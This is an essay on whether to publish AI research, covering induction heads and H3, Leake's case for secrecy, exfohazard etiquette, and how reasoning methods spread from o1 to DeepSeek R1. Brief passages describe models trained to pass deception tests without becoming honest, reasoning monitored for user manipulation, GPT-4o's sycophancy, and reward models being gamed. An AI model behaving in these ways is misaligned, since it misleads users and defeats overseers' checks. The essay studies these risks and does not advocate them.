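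Poli and colleagues report that a Hyena model with 355 million parameters matched a transformer's performance using 20% less training computation, although a smaller version saved almost none. A Hyena layer was slower than highly optimised attention on texts below about 4,000 tokens, but twice as fast at about 8,000 and 100 times as fast at 64,000.

Ho and colleagues estimated that computation needs halve every eight months. At that rate, a 20% saving is worth about two and a half months of progress. The advantage on very long texts could have been worth much more if it had carried over to large models, but the main experiments only used models with fewer than a billion parameters.

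### What leading models use

Hyena did not replace attention. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists the designs of eleven of the strongest open-weight models of September 2026, and all eleven use some form of attention. However, five, including Kimi K3 and three Qwen3.8 models, combine it with layers that carry a fixed-size state, usually about three such layers for each attention layer. The survey leaves out companies that don't publish their designs, so it doesn't show what the best closed models use.

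Developers keep the attention layers because, as the H3 tests showed, a state of fixed size can't hold every detail of a long text. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) names precise recall as the reason for combining attention with state layers. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that replacing one state layer with a newer one raised mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters. According to *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026), state layers become faster than attention at about 8,000 tokens.

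It is much less clear that research on induction heads influenced these models. Kimi K3 and the Qwen models use state layers that look up what the state already holds for a token and write only the correction. Tan and colleagues date the first design of this type to 2021, the year before the Anthropic study. Combining state-space layers with attention wasn't new either, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge.

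H3 more likely influenced later hybrid models through Mamba, a state-space design from 2023 that Jamba and Nemotron-H use. Tri Dao, one of two lead authors on the H3 paper, created Mamba with Albert Gu, so H3 probably had some influence, but nobody has measured it. The H3 paper's tests may have lasted better than its design. Tan and colleagues cite them, along with a later study showing that a good average score can hide poor recall, as reasons to examine how state layers store and retrieve information.

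Hybrid designs also make safety research harder, because much of what interpretability researchers learned about transformers may not apply to them. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* describes their internal activity as poorly understood, but researchers have begun to explain it. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that the state layers in hybrids help determine what to look for, and the attention layers then retrieve it.

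### Hobbhahn and Chan's criteria

H3 was one reason Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, two alignment researchers, wrote a 2023 analysis of when to publish interpretability work. They saw no general answer, because the decision depends mainly on the differential effect of each piece of work.

They described three ways in which interpretability could make AI more capable. Trying to make a network easier to understand might directly improve it, though they knew of no case. A finding might inspire someone else's design, as happened with H3 and Hyena, whose designers confirmed the connection. Good tools could let engineers see whether a network had learned a particular concept, so they could correct its training sooner.

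Their criteria are easier to judge when applied to the induction-heads paper:

| Question | Hobbhahn and Chan's view | The induction-heads paper |
|---|---|---|
| How basic is the finding? | Basic insights carry the most risk, because they can change how people design networks. Methods for detecting what a network represents carry less, and further examples of a known result very little. | A basic insight |
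| Who needs to read it? | Most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a small community, while most machine-learning researchers care more about capabilities. | Anyone could read it |
| Can the authors take it back? | No, so they should be cautious by default. | H3 followed within nine months |
| How large could the effect be? | A few publications do most of the good and most of the harm, so a harmless record proves little. | Small, as far as anyone can tell |
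| What is the alternative? | Progress that comes from understanding may be safer than progress from scale and trial and error. | The designs it inspired were not clearly easier to understand |

Hobbhahn and Chan treated publication as a matter of degree. A researcher can send a document to a few trusted people, post it on a forum where many readers care about alignment, put a paper online for everyone, or present it at a large conference. They wanted work with high potential to advance AI capabilities to go first to a few trusted people and organisations, and work with low potential to be shared widely. They advised researchers who were unsure to ask someone more senior, and told beginners not to worry much about a first project.

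Two concerns about publishing interpretability research have little to do with capabilities. If researchers publish a test for deception, developers may train models to pass it without making them honest. Future AI systems may also read about the methods people use to examine them. Both are reasons to keep some tests unpublished, even if they wouldn't help anyone build a stronger model.

Under these criteria, the induction-heads paper should probably have gone to a small group first. The claim most useful to a designer was that one ability accounts for most in-context learning. Transformer attention does many things, and this claim identified the one to reproduce. That makes it an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense, because it draws people's attention to a useful idea.

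Secrecy would probably have helped little, however. Anthropic had already described induction heads in an earlier paper. Fu and colleagues took the associative recall test from a 2016 paper on a different kind of neural network, and the existing state-space models fell short on that test too. A group trying to find out why its models lagged behind transformers could have started with that test.

When another researcher presented H3 as a real example of interpretability speeding up capabilities, Chan replied that it shouldn't change anyone's mind much. He wrote that people had credited interpretability with advances before, but as far as he knew, none of those advances had contributed to the best models. His judgement has held up for H3 and Hyena, but it is less secure for state layers in general, which are now used in models with trillions of parameters.

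### Four positions on openness

Nate Soares of MIRI supported interpretability research and thought in 2023 that the field needed to grow, which secrecy would hinder. He guessed that it was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But he expected that if it ever succeeded well enough to matter for safety, it would first lead to serious capability improvements. He thought researchers should then share their results only within a network of people from several organisations who had committed not to use them to advance the capabilities frontier. He considered it much more urgent to stop people from publishing plain capabilities research.

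H3 suggests that the moment to close the field will be hard to recognise, because a general study of how models learn led to a new design in under a year. This doesn't refute him, since he estimated that openness was still right when the induction-heads paper came out. Choosing the network's members would also be difficult. One participant in the debate pointed out that Anthropic was the biggest publisher of interpretability research and had not committed to avoid advancing capabilities. The network would miss much of the best work without Anthropic, but including it would mean trusting a frontier developer to keep findings from its own engineers.

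Other participants thought that publishing helps safety more than capabilities because so few people study interpretability. Suppose a paper saves a month's work for 10 of the 200 interpretability researchers and 100 of the 20,000 capabilities researchers. Ten times as many capabilities researchers benefit, but the paper helps 5% of the smaller field and 0.5% of the larger one.

The record so far fits this argument fairly well. H3 and Hyena made little visible difference to a very large field, while the Anthropic study gave interpretability one of its central subjects, induction heads. For example, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues at ETH Zürich later found, in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), that in a simplified transformer the training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the text's length. This bears directly on the worry about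 abilities that emerge abruptly. The argument's weakness is that it relies on averages. If a few findings do most of the harm, a single one that led to a much better design could outweigh many harmless papers.

A more pessimistic group holds that understanding a network and improving it are the same thing, and that interpretability has been harmless only because it has achieved so little. One researcher whom Hobbhahn and Chan consulted thought alignment would require enough insight to write a program as good as GPT-2 by hand instead of training it. Someone with that much insight could very likely build far better models too. The researcher compared this to quantum mechanics, which has no separate branches for reactors and bombs.

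Designers took up induction heads quickly, which supports this view, since few mechanisms in language models were as well understood. But the designers of H3 made little use of the mechanism. They needed to know what attention could do that their own models couldn't, and they could have learned that by giving both the same test, without looking inside either. Moreover, many methods of making networks easier to interpret also make them perform worse, according to Stephen Casper, another researcher whom Hobbhahn and Chan consulted.

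Another participant wanted interpretability researchers to concentrate on models' values rather than on how models work in general, because findings about values would be less useful to designers. Critics answered that narrow research can miss problems nobody has thought of yet.

The last group expects good interpretability tools to come only from wide use. Cars, guns and programming libraries improved through thousands of small changes by people who used them and complained about them. If interpretability is like that, a closed group can't produce tools that work. One supporter would accept AI capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could then easily look inside their models. The induction-heads case provides little evidence about this position, because it concerns a finding that others could apply after reading a single paper. Secrecy probably does more harm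 to tools than to findings, because a secret finding can still be correct but a tool with few users may never become reliable.

### Improvements to models so far

The most direct recent assessment is Potts's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). Potts, who works on interpretability at Stanford, rejects the complaint that the field hasn't led to better models. He cites a 2013 method for analysing image networks, which its inventors used to find the best image classifier of the time. He credits the discovery of induction heads with better state-space models, naming H3 and a later design, BASED. His other examples include better image models and improved steering of language models, which means changing their behaviour by intervening on their internal activity.

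Potts also counts informal studies of how networks behave as interpretability, such as the work on how transformers represent the position of each word, which helped make today's very long prompts possible. This is probably his strongest evidence that leading models have benefited, but it depends on a definition of interpretability broad enough to include much of ordinary engineering. If interpretability means only reverse engineering networks, his examples show gains in particular kinds of model, but they don't include a case in which such work clearly made a leading language model more capable.

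He is less positive about interpretability's effect on safety. He thinks it may help in the long run but has not come close to making AI safer. In his view, most gains so far came from testing how models behave, adjusting their training and building sound software around them. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its answers, and the company corrected it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody analysed the model's internal workings to detect or fix the problem.

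This weakens the case for openness as well as the case for secrecy. Hobbhahn and Chan accepted some risk of advancing capabilities because they expected a benefit to alignment, but three years after the induction-heads paper, Potts could not name a success for safety. He concludes that the field should produce more concrete improvements to models and depend less on safety as its purpose, which would alarm people who fear a rogue AI. Yet he would not abandon the safety work. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he writes, he would rely on adversarial testing of its behaviour in the near term and invest in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail.

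## A call to stop publishing AI research, 2024

Hobbhahn and Chan wanted researchers to judge each interpretability paper separately. In *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, Tamsin Leake (2024) argued that the judgement would almost always go against publishing. She asked alignment researchers to keep ideas and results about AI out of papers and off LessWrong, and to discuss them only privately with trusted colleagues. Leake is co-founder and head of research at Orthogonal, which works on agent foundations, the theory of how an artificial agent could have and pursue goals. Most commenters on her post disagreed with its conclusion.

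### Leake's argument

Leake thinks that building an aligned superintelligence is much harder than building just any superintelligence, and that more of the work has to happen in sequence. Far more people, with far more resources, are also trying to build just any superintelligence. Alignment research therefore starts behind but has to finish first, so Leake wants researchers to ask whether a publication helps alignment more than capabilities, rather than simply whether it helps alignment.

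She thinks it almost never does, because hardly any research helps only alignment. In her view, an aligned design is only a few changes away from an unaligned one, and no alignment plan is harmless if carried out badly. She adds that if alignment researchers also tend to reason better than others, they already have more of the ideas they need, so publishing a new idea helps everyone else more than it helps them.

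The essay *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* gives a further reason. Researchers have to understand an AI better to aim it at a goal, and that understanding shows them where its design limits its performance. The essay guesses that the first big gains in capability would come before those in alignment. H3 is a small example of an insight that quickly helped designers, though it didn't clearly improve the leading models.

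*Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* rejects Leake's premise that alignment is behind. It argues that AI systems are basically learning to do what their users intend. If the classic fears were right, training them with more and more reinforcement learning should have given them strange goals, but they remain "really nice and somewhat naive". If that continues, Leake's argument loses its urgency. But good behaviour in present systems is weak evidence of how systems that could overpower their overseers would behave.

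Leake would still publish posts that help people reason better, or that persuade capabilities researchers that their alignment plans won't work. When a reader asked which alignment research was good to publish, she named work on what to aim an AI at rather than how to aim it. Her examples included decision theory and corrigibility, the study of AI systems that accept correction. Another reader objected that even talking about "agency" in AI helps capabilities, and Leake conceded that some of this work might backfire as RLHF did. Her exception covers much of her own field, and researchers in other fields, who also know their own work best, could claim exceptions just as sincerely.

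### Leake's answers to objections

Leake answers the objection that an idea is already known by saying that this is a matter of degree. An idea can be in print without being on many people's minds, and anyone who repeats it makes it a little better known. Even someone who warns that an idea is dangerous tells readers that it is powerful. This is Bostrom's attention hazard applied to everyday conversation.

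Leake applies the same reasoning to spreading the news that AI is powerful. She thinks, though she isn't sure, that the people it prompts to build AI do more damage than the people it frightens can prevent, because one capable builder is enough to kill everyone. MIRI made the opposite bet when it turned to public communication.

Leake holds that only the direction of a post's effect matters, however small the effect, because the overall risk is partly the sum of many small contributions. One commenter replied that anyone who accepts no harm at all can do nothing, so she has to say how much capabilities progress she would tolerate. The smaller an effect is, the harder it is to tell whether it raises or lowers the risk, so her answer gives the least guidance about the ordinary posts she most wants to stop.

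The obvious objection is that nobody can solve alignment if nobody publishes. Leake concedes that silence makes it harder but thinks publishing freely, as researchers do now, is worse. She cites an essay in which Yudkowsky urged people to act with "dignity" even if they expected to fail. Her critics cited the same essay against her. Yudkowsky had defined dignity as whatever improves humanity's odds of survival, measured on a logarithmic scale, so appealing to it doesn't settle whether silence improves those odds.

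In the comments, Leake described a more modest aim. She thought many people published by default, without weighing the effect, and that those who did weigh it tended to overrate the benefit. Several of her critics agreed with her on these points.

### The test in numbers

An invented example makes Leake's test exact. Suppose that safety research needs 10 more years and that dangerous AI is 8 years away, so safety arrives 2 years late. A publication can shorten both times:

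| Publication | Safety ready in | Dangerous AI in | Safety late by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 8 years | 2 years |
| Speeds safety by 5%, capability by 2% | 9.5 years | 7.84 years | 1.66 years |
| Speeds safety by 1%, capability by 2% | 9.9 years | 7.84 years | 2.06 years |

Let *S* and *C* be the years that safety and capability still need, and let *s* and *c* be the fractions by which the publication shortens them. The gap is then

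*S*(1 − *s*) − *C*(1 − *c*) = (*S* − *C*) − (*Ss* − *Cc*)

The publication narrows the gap if *Ss* is greater than *Cc*, which means that it saves safety more time than it saves capability. In percentages, the condition is

*c*/*s* < *S*/*C* = 10/8 = 1.25

The publication leaves the gap between safety and capability unchanged if its percentage effect on capability is 1.25 times its effect on safety. For example, a paper that speeds up safety by 4% and capability by 5% saves 0.4 years on each, so the gap stays at 2 years.

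The number of capabilities researchers matters less to this test than Leake suggests, because the same help speeds up a small field more than a large one, as defenders of publishing interpretability work had argued. One commenter estimated that capabilities researchers outnumber safety researchers by more than ten to one. If the ratio is exactly ten to one and progress depends only on labour, a paper that saves every user the same amount of work widens the gap only if it helps more than 12.5 capabilities researchers for every safety researcher. Leake can answer that capabilities researchers have more computers and may therefore get more out of the same idea.

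The commenter used a similar calculation to argue against silence. Even if every safety researcher switched to capabilities research, capabilities would advance less than 10% faster. In the example, removing a contribution of that size would delay dangerous AI from 8 years to 8.8 at most. If silence halved the speed of safety research, as the commenter supposed, safety would take 20 years instead of 10, and the gap between dangerous AI and safety would grow from 2 years to 11.2. Silence would avoid widening the gap only if it delayed safety by no more than 0.8 years, or 8%.

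Another participant offered RLHF as a counterexample. The commenter doubted that RLHF had mattered that much and thought that people worried about safety had sped up AI mainly by doing capabilities research directly.

The model leaves out a lot. Safety arrives late in every row of the table, so if the dates were certain, neither publication would prevent the danger. Small changes matter only because the dates are uncertain. If the gap follows a bell curve centred on 2 years with a standard deviation of 5 years, safety has a 34.5% chance of arriving first. The better publication raises this to 37.0%, and the worse one lowers it to 34.0%.

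The model also treats the two times as independent. Christiano found that methods such as debate began to work only with more capable models, so progress in capability can bring safety closer too. On the other hand, if alignment needs more sequential steps, as Leake thinks, saving a few researchers some work will shorten the time it takes by less than their share of the field suggests. A publication that saves both sides half a year leaves the gap unchanged, but governments have half a year less to agree on limits.

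The larger practical problem is that nobody can measure *s* and *c* for a real paper nearly as accurately as this threshold requires. The test works only in lopsided cases. In the rest, the outcome depends on the researcher's assumptions about the value of ideas and what is lost by not publishing.

### Thinking about AI in private

One commenter called Leake's proposal undignified. The commenter argued that nobody can think about aligning AI without thinking about AI, and that the ablest people can't think well under "paranoid secrecy". Millidge had made a similar complaint about secrecy inside organisations. The commenter had recently studied the basics of deep learning and written some posts about them, and thought the posts had helped readers understand the technology and so make better decisions. A supporter of Leake's position replied that the posts were a good example of what to share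 only in private messages.

The same commenter asked where Leake would draw the line. A program that composes music is plainly capabilities research, and although its makers aren't aiming at superintelligence, it attracts money to AI and gives companies a reason to make more chips. The commenter also asked whether researchers who build models of how primates see should stop, and whether Alan Turing and Charles Babbage should have kept quiet. The commenter wanted to show, without ridiculing caution, how hard it is to define "trusted alignment researchers" by a principle that doesn't simply favour whoever is drawing the line.

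The commenter leogao agreed that researchers should be careful about spreading capabilities ideas, but thought that fear of saying things greatly harms discussion of alignment, and that being afraid to think about capabilities at all does even more harm. Leogao thought alignment researchers need to understand in depth how the best capabilities researchers expect to reach human-level AI, even if they disagree with them.

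Chan disputed Leake's claim that alignment researchers need fewer ideas from outside. A capabilities researcher can change a training method and see whether the model's error falls. Someone with a theory of how an AI might come to deceive its trainers often has no comparable test, and can stay wrong for a long time unless other people criticise the theory. If Chan is right, withholding an idea harms alignment research more than it harms capabilities research, and I think this is the best argument against Leake in the discussion.

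Not publishing would also make it hard for newcomers to show that they can do research. Another commenter thought it would put off universities, whose support had already helped with AI policy.

### What an idea is worth

Leake assumes that ideas are valuable to the people who read them, but Leogao thinks she greatly overestimates their value. Ideas that greatly improve capabilities are rare, and most papers on AI make no real progress. Someone with a good idea but no reputation for being right will struggle to convince anyone, because other researchers are busy promoting their own plans. Researchers have far too many proposals to try and little knowledge of which ones work, so they learn to ignore any that lack strong evidence or a respected backer.

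Chan agreed, citing the history of deep learning. Some standard techniques work for reasons other than those their inventors gave. Other ideas were brilliant but turned out to be nearly useless, including much of the work on Bayesian neural networks, which represent a model's uncertainty about its own parameters. Newcomers rarely hear about the failures, so they overrate how much progress came from insight, and they may not know what leading companies have already tried in secret. Like Millidge, Chan thought that people who are afraid to investigate an idea may keep overrating it.

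Chan would reconsider publishing a simple trick that makes training more efficient if its inventor had confirmed it in small or medium-sized experiments. But people rarely find and confirm such a trick by accident. Anyone running those experiments should notice that they are doing capabilities research, which Leake's readers already agreed they shouldn't publish. Chan knew of very few, if any, capabilities insights that had come from alignment work. He asked Leake for examples and suggested that a trusted third party could check any that were too dangerous to name.

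By leogao's standard, evidence that a method works is more hazardous than a proposal for a new one. A careful study of which published methods still work at large scale would therefore be more hazardous than a forum post with ten new suggestions, but it would also be more useful to safety researchers who want to know how quickly AI is improving.

A participant in another discussion accepted most of this and still recommended silence. The participant argued that someone at every leading laboratory has probably already had almost any idea an alignment researcher might have, but the idea stalls because large experiments are expensive and the people who allocate the budget have to believe in it. Public discussion can persuade them. If everyone is talking about an idea, a leading researcher may keep thinking about it until a workable version appears, and will be less embarrassed if an expensive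 test fails.

This is a better defence of Leake's answer about known ideas than the one she gave. But it applies much less to a single post by someone unknown, as Byrnes had pointed out. It also conflicts with her view that every small contribution counts, unless attention builds steadily from many minor posts. Neither side offered evidence about how laboratories choose their experiments.

Another commenter compared the dispute with one in computer security. For decades, people who found a flaw in a program argued over whether to tell its maker, who might ignore or sue them, or the public, which includes criminals. The Antisec movement wanted to keep methods of attack unpublished because they take skill to develop but are easy to use. It lost, and the security industry now largely accepts disclosure. Someone replied that AI research is more like research that makes viruses more dangerous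 in order to study them. A software company can usually repair a flaw once it learns of it, but nobody has a comparably quick defence against a rogue AI. On this view, publishing would become safer as defences improved.

### Helpful and aligned

Leake considers work that makes AI helpful or understandable especially risky, because a helpful AI will help anyone, including people carelessly trying to build a superintelligence. The commenter who had called her proposal undignified found this puzzling, because alignment researchers had feared that nobody knew how to make an AI helpful. If developers could now make an AI do what its user wants, her only objection seemed to be that the wrong people would use it.

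The most charitable reading Oliver Habryka could find was that a system can be helpful in the short term without being aligned. It may flatter its users, or behave well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave. Habryka doubts that progress on short-term helpfulness carries over well to the harder problem of alignment. He thinks it will most likely help developers build dangerous systems faster, and so mostly makes the world slightly worse.

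He also repeated his earlier complaint about RLHF, that more profitable AI attracts more investment. Companies keep the profits, while the risk of extinction falls on everyone and doesn't appear in the companies' costs. In the numerical test, *c* would have to include the effect of the extra money, which nobody can determine by reading a paper.

Chan saw this as the main disagreement. He wrote that if current work on interpretability and helpfulness contributes nothing to real alignment, then Leake is right that people should stop publishing it, but they should also stop doing it. Leake would have to show that the work is useless, and Chan thought her post only hinted at this. His point is a strong objection to a complete ban, but it is weaker if the work helps alignment a little and capabilities more, because a researcher could then reasonably continue it in private.

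### Private channels

Leake admitted that alignment researchers had no system for sharing research privately. She advised them to keep their ideas to themselves until one existed. If they found that too hard, she advised them to stop thinking about AI and do something else, such as play a video game.

One commenter proposed restricted forum posts, which would show members only a title and a summary until they declared that they were about to read the rest. The forum would record every reader and freeze the account of anyone who opened suspiciously many posts. Another commenter proposed encrypting each post for a list of chosen readers, so that the forum's server never held a readable copy. Others pointed out that readers can take screenshots and that people lose their encryption keys.

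A deeper objection was that a community large enough to compete with the leading companies would attract spies. Splitting it into small, sealed groups might keep spies out but would leave the groups too isolated to solve the problem. Chan suggested relying on research organisations whose members already trust one another. These could release findings in stages, much as he and Hobbhahn had proposed.

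*Consider keeping your threat models private* discusses a narrower restriction. Researchers would stop posting new threat models, meaning accounts of how an AI might do harm, because developers train models on public text. They could instead send each threat model to the few organisations able to act on it. But independent researchers would then know less about the risks that leading groups take most seriously, and the private discussion would miss outsiders' contributions. Leake's proposal has both drawbacks on a much larger scale.

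### Ruthenis's rule

Private discussion also requires people to keep secrets that they consider silly. Suppose Alice tells Bob about a finding that she thinks is an exfohazard, but Bob thinks it is wrong, irrelevant or common knowledge. He might want to refute it in a public post, but Thane Ruthenis argues in *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* that he shouldn't.

Ruthenis reasons that some researcher's view of the danger is roughly correct, but nobody can tell whose, and almost everyone else finds it unconvincing. If all researchers shared whatever they considered harmless, the information that really is dangerous would leak too. The alternative is for researchers to confide only in people who already share their views, but then each group would hear only its own opinions.

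The rule makes an exception for information that Bob already knew or that his own research later leads him to, which he may discuss freely. Otherwise, a stranger could stop him from ever mentioning birds by declaring them an exfohazard. Under the rule, telling Bob something makes him no more likely to spread it, so Alice can consult him fairly safely. Ruthenis admits that some risk remains, because Bob could use the finding in his own work, or it could steer his research until he rediscovers it and wrongly believes he would have done so anyway.

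One reader took the rule to mean that if Alice talks openly about her research and Bob considers it hazardous, nobody who has heard about it from her may repeat it. That would let the most worried person veto everyone else's work, in a field where somebody considers almost anything exfohazardous. Under Leake's narrower reading, only the worries of the person who told you the information count. Ruthenis confirmed this reading and restated the rule with a time limit. If Bob hears something from someone who considers it exfohazardous, he must tell nobody until the date he would have learned it anyway. For example, if Alice tells him in March about a result she considers exfohazardous, and he would otherwise have read about it in a journal in June, he has to stay silent until June.

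The reader accepted this version but thought it followed from ordinary good manners about confidences. Ruthenis spells it out because an exfohazard doesn't feel like an ordinary confidence. A personal secret is sensitive because its owner minds who knows it, so people ask the owner before repeating it. Whether a technical finding is dangerous seems to be a matter of fact, so someone who thinks the finding is harmless may feel free to talk about it.

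Even the narrow rule leaves the worried person some power. Alice can restrict Bob just by telling him something before he would have come across it, and he can't publicly refute her if she is wrong. She could avoid most of this by first asking whether he accepts the condition. Bob also has to estimate when he would have learned the secret, and if he wants to talk about it, he has a reason to choose an early date. The rule doesn't remove the unilateralist's curse either. If several people make the same discovery separately, they have no duty to one another to keep it secret, so the least worried of them can still publish it.

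## Reasoning models, 2024 to 2026

Leake and her critics disagreed about whether withholding a method delays anyone, and neither side had measured a delay. OpenAI had tried withholding on a small scale in February 2019, when it announced its language model GPT-2 but held back the trained weights of the larger versions because people could use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It planned to release them in stages. Within months, two master's students at Brown University had built and published their own version, according to *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020). They wanted to show that publishing only part of the work was futile because a malicious person could easily do what they had done. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) cites a critic who suspected that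 OpenAI was trying to create hype. GPT-2 is a weak test of whether withholding a method works, because OpenAI had explained how it built the model and withheld only the weights.

### What OpenAI kept back

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length in writing before it answers. On the AIME, a mathematics exam for the best American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that large-scale reinforcement learning taught the model to use its reasoning productively, and that its accuracy kept rising with more of this training and with more time to think. OpenAI didn't describe the training problems, the algorithm, or how it rewarded the model.

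OpenAI also hid most of o1's reasoning. Apart from a few published examples, users saw only a summary, although they paid for the hidden text, as the programmer Simon Willison complained in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*. OpenAI's safety reason was that it hoped to monitor the raw reasoning for signs that a model was, for example, manipulating its user. That works only if nobody trains the model to make its reasoning look acceptable, and OpenAI didn't want the public to see reasoning that hadn't been trained in this way. It also cited user experience and "competitive advantage". The safety reason is a fair one for hiding the reasoning from users, but it doesn't apply to the training method, which OpenAI left out without giving a reason. Commercial advantage would explain both decisions.

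### How DeepSeek trained R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with similar scores. DeepSeek published the weights under a licence that lets anyone reuse them, along with a paper on the method, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had learned only to predict text. They gave it problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics questions with a definite result and programming tasks with test cases. The model made 16 attempts at each problem. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, with a further reward for keeping to the required format. Each attempt *i* then got a score that compared its reward *r*ᵢ with those of the other attempts at the same problem:

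*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Ignoring the format reward, if 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, each correct one scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the text of the high-scoring attempts more likely and that of the others less likely. Guo and colleagues avoided RLHF's reward models for these problems because a system trained for a long time finds ways to get high scores from such a model without solving the problem.

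R1-Zero, the first version, was trained with reinforcement learning and was not shown how to reason. During training, its accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its attempts grew longer, it began to check and revise its work, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. However, its output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, the team first trained the model on a few thousand readable examples, then used reinforcement learning, then trained it on about 800,000 further examples. A final round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

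| Test | o1, September 2024 | o1, December 2024 | R1, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 74.4% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH, competition problems | 94.8% | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| Codeforces, programming contests (rating) | 1,673 | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 77.3% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| Aider, code editing in several languages | not given | 61.7% | 53.3% |
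| SimpleQA, factual recall | not given | 47.0% | 30.1% |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics and programming contests, where a computer can check the answers. It did worse than o1 in science, practical programming and factual knowledge. The December figures for o1 are OpenAI's own, because DeepSeek had trouble getting access to the model from mainland China.

In a later version of the paper, Guo and colleagues put the cost of this training at $294,000, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, and training R1 took about 80 hours on the same chips. The figure excludes salaries, preparatory experiments on a smaller model, and the cost of training the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. A company that already had a strong base model could therefore add reasoning for a few hundred thousand dollars, but a newcomer would have needed far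 more.

### Cheap follow-ups

Others soon added reasoning to existing models with much less computing power. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,000 questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking, which let users see its reasoning, answer them. They chose 1,000 hard and varied questions from the results and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to imitate the reasoning. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, or about 7 chip-hours, compared with 147,000 for R1. The s1 figure leaves out the work of collecting and choosing the examples.

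They also found a simple way to make the model think longer. Whenever it was about to stop, they added the word "Wait", and it often went on to find a mistake. This raised its AIME score from 50% to 57%.

| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before training | none | 26.7% | 49.0% |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | 43.3% | 56.8% |
| s1 | 1,000 | 56.7% | 59.6% |
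| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | 63.3% | 58.1% |
| DeepSeek's own 32-billion-parameter copy of R1 | 800,000 | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| o1-preview, OpenAI's early version | unknown | 44.6% | 73.3% |

Muennighoff and colleagues emphasise that s1 beat o1-preview in competition mathematics, but the margin was only about four of the AIME's 30 problems, and s1 was far behind on science questions. OpenAI's graphs had shown accuracy climbing as the model thought for longer, and s1 produced a similar curve. *It's Not That Simple* (Wu, 2025) makes the more basic criticism that most of s1's curve comes from cutting its reasoning short, which lowers the score, and that adding "Wait" contributes little. By contrast, models trained with reinforcement learning, such as R1, learn to exceed their earlier best score when they think for longer.

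Only 54% of the solutions that s1 learned from were correct, and training on all 59,000 questions helped little more than training on the chosen 1,000. This suggests that the model mainly learned from the examples how to use knowledge it already had. If so, the secret behind o1 was small compared with everything that goes into a base model, which made it harder to keep.

### What spread the ability

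OpenAI's announcement revealed that the approach worked, which is an idea hazard, and named reinforcement learning as the means. Many groups tried to reproduce o1. Muennighoff and colleagues list attempts that used tree search, in which a program explores many possible next steps, and attempts that used several cooperating models. Secrecy slowed these groups, because the method that worked for DeepSeek was simpler. But before the end of 2024, Alibaba's Qwen team had released QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model that scored 50% on the AIME, more than o1-preview. Alibaba didn't disclose its method either, so at least two Chinese companies built reasoning models without a published method to follow. DeepSeek was also well prepared. In early 2024, before anyone outside OpenAI had seen o1, its researchers had published the algorithm it later used for R1.

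DeepSeek then published its recipe, which showed other developers that they could train a reasoning model by checking only its final answers, without first writing out worked solutions. It most helped groups that had a good base model and a few hundred chips but had not found the method themselves. It is hard to tell how much time the recipe saved them, because DeepSeek published the model's weights with it.

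Anyone who downloaded R1's weights could skip the training. R1 is too large for an ordinary computer, but DeepSeek also released six smaller models it had trained on R1's output, the smallest with 1.5 billion parameters. Guo and colleagues concede that anyone can train a public model further in ways that damage its safety protections.

Distillation was the cheapest route, and it works best when the stronger model's output includes its reasoning. OpenAI had partly closed this route by hiding o1's reasoning. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University still reported in November 2024 that they had trained a Qwen model on about 5,000 of o1's answers. Then Google displayed its own model's reasoning and DeepSeek released R1 openly, so outsiders no longer needed o1's. Sky-T1 was trained on QwQ's output, and Bespoke-32B on R1's.

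OpenAI could have kept the news secret only by not selling the model. Concealing the method seems to have held back the less capable groups until a competitor published, and concealing the reasoning stopped working once competitors showed theirs. Kembery (2024) had warned in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* that small, cheap models would undermine rules that apply only above a set amount of training computation. For example, a regulator who watches for large training runs would not notice one that takes 26 minutes.

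### Did publishing R1 help attackers or defenders?

Shevlane and Dafoe list factors for deciding whether a publication helps people misuse a technology more than it helps people protect against misuse. They had deliberate attacks in mind, but they add that the same factors apply to careless use, and a rogue AI could come from either.

The first question on the list is whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba already had reasoning models by January 2025, so the R1 paper gave little help to developers at their level. A less talented group might have needed much longer to find the method without the paper. Once one group had it, the method would have spread easily, because the central idea can be explained in a page.

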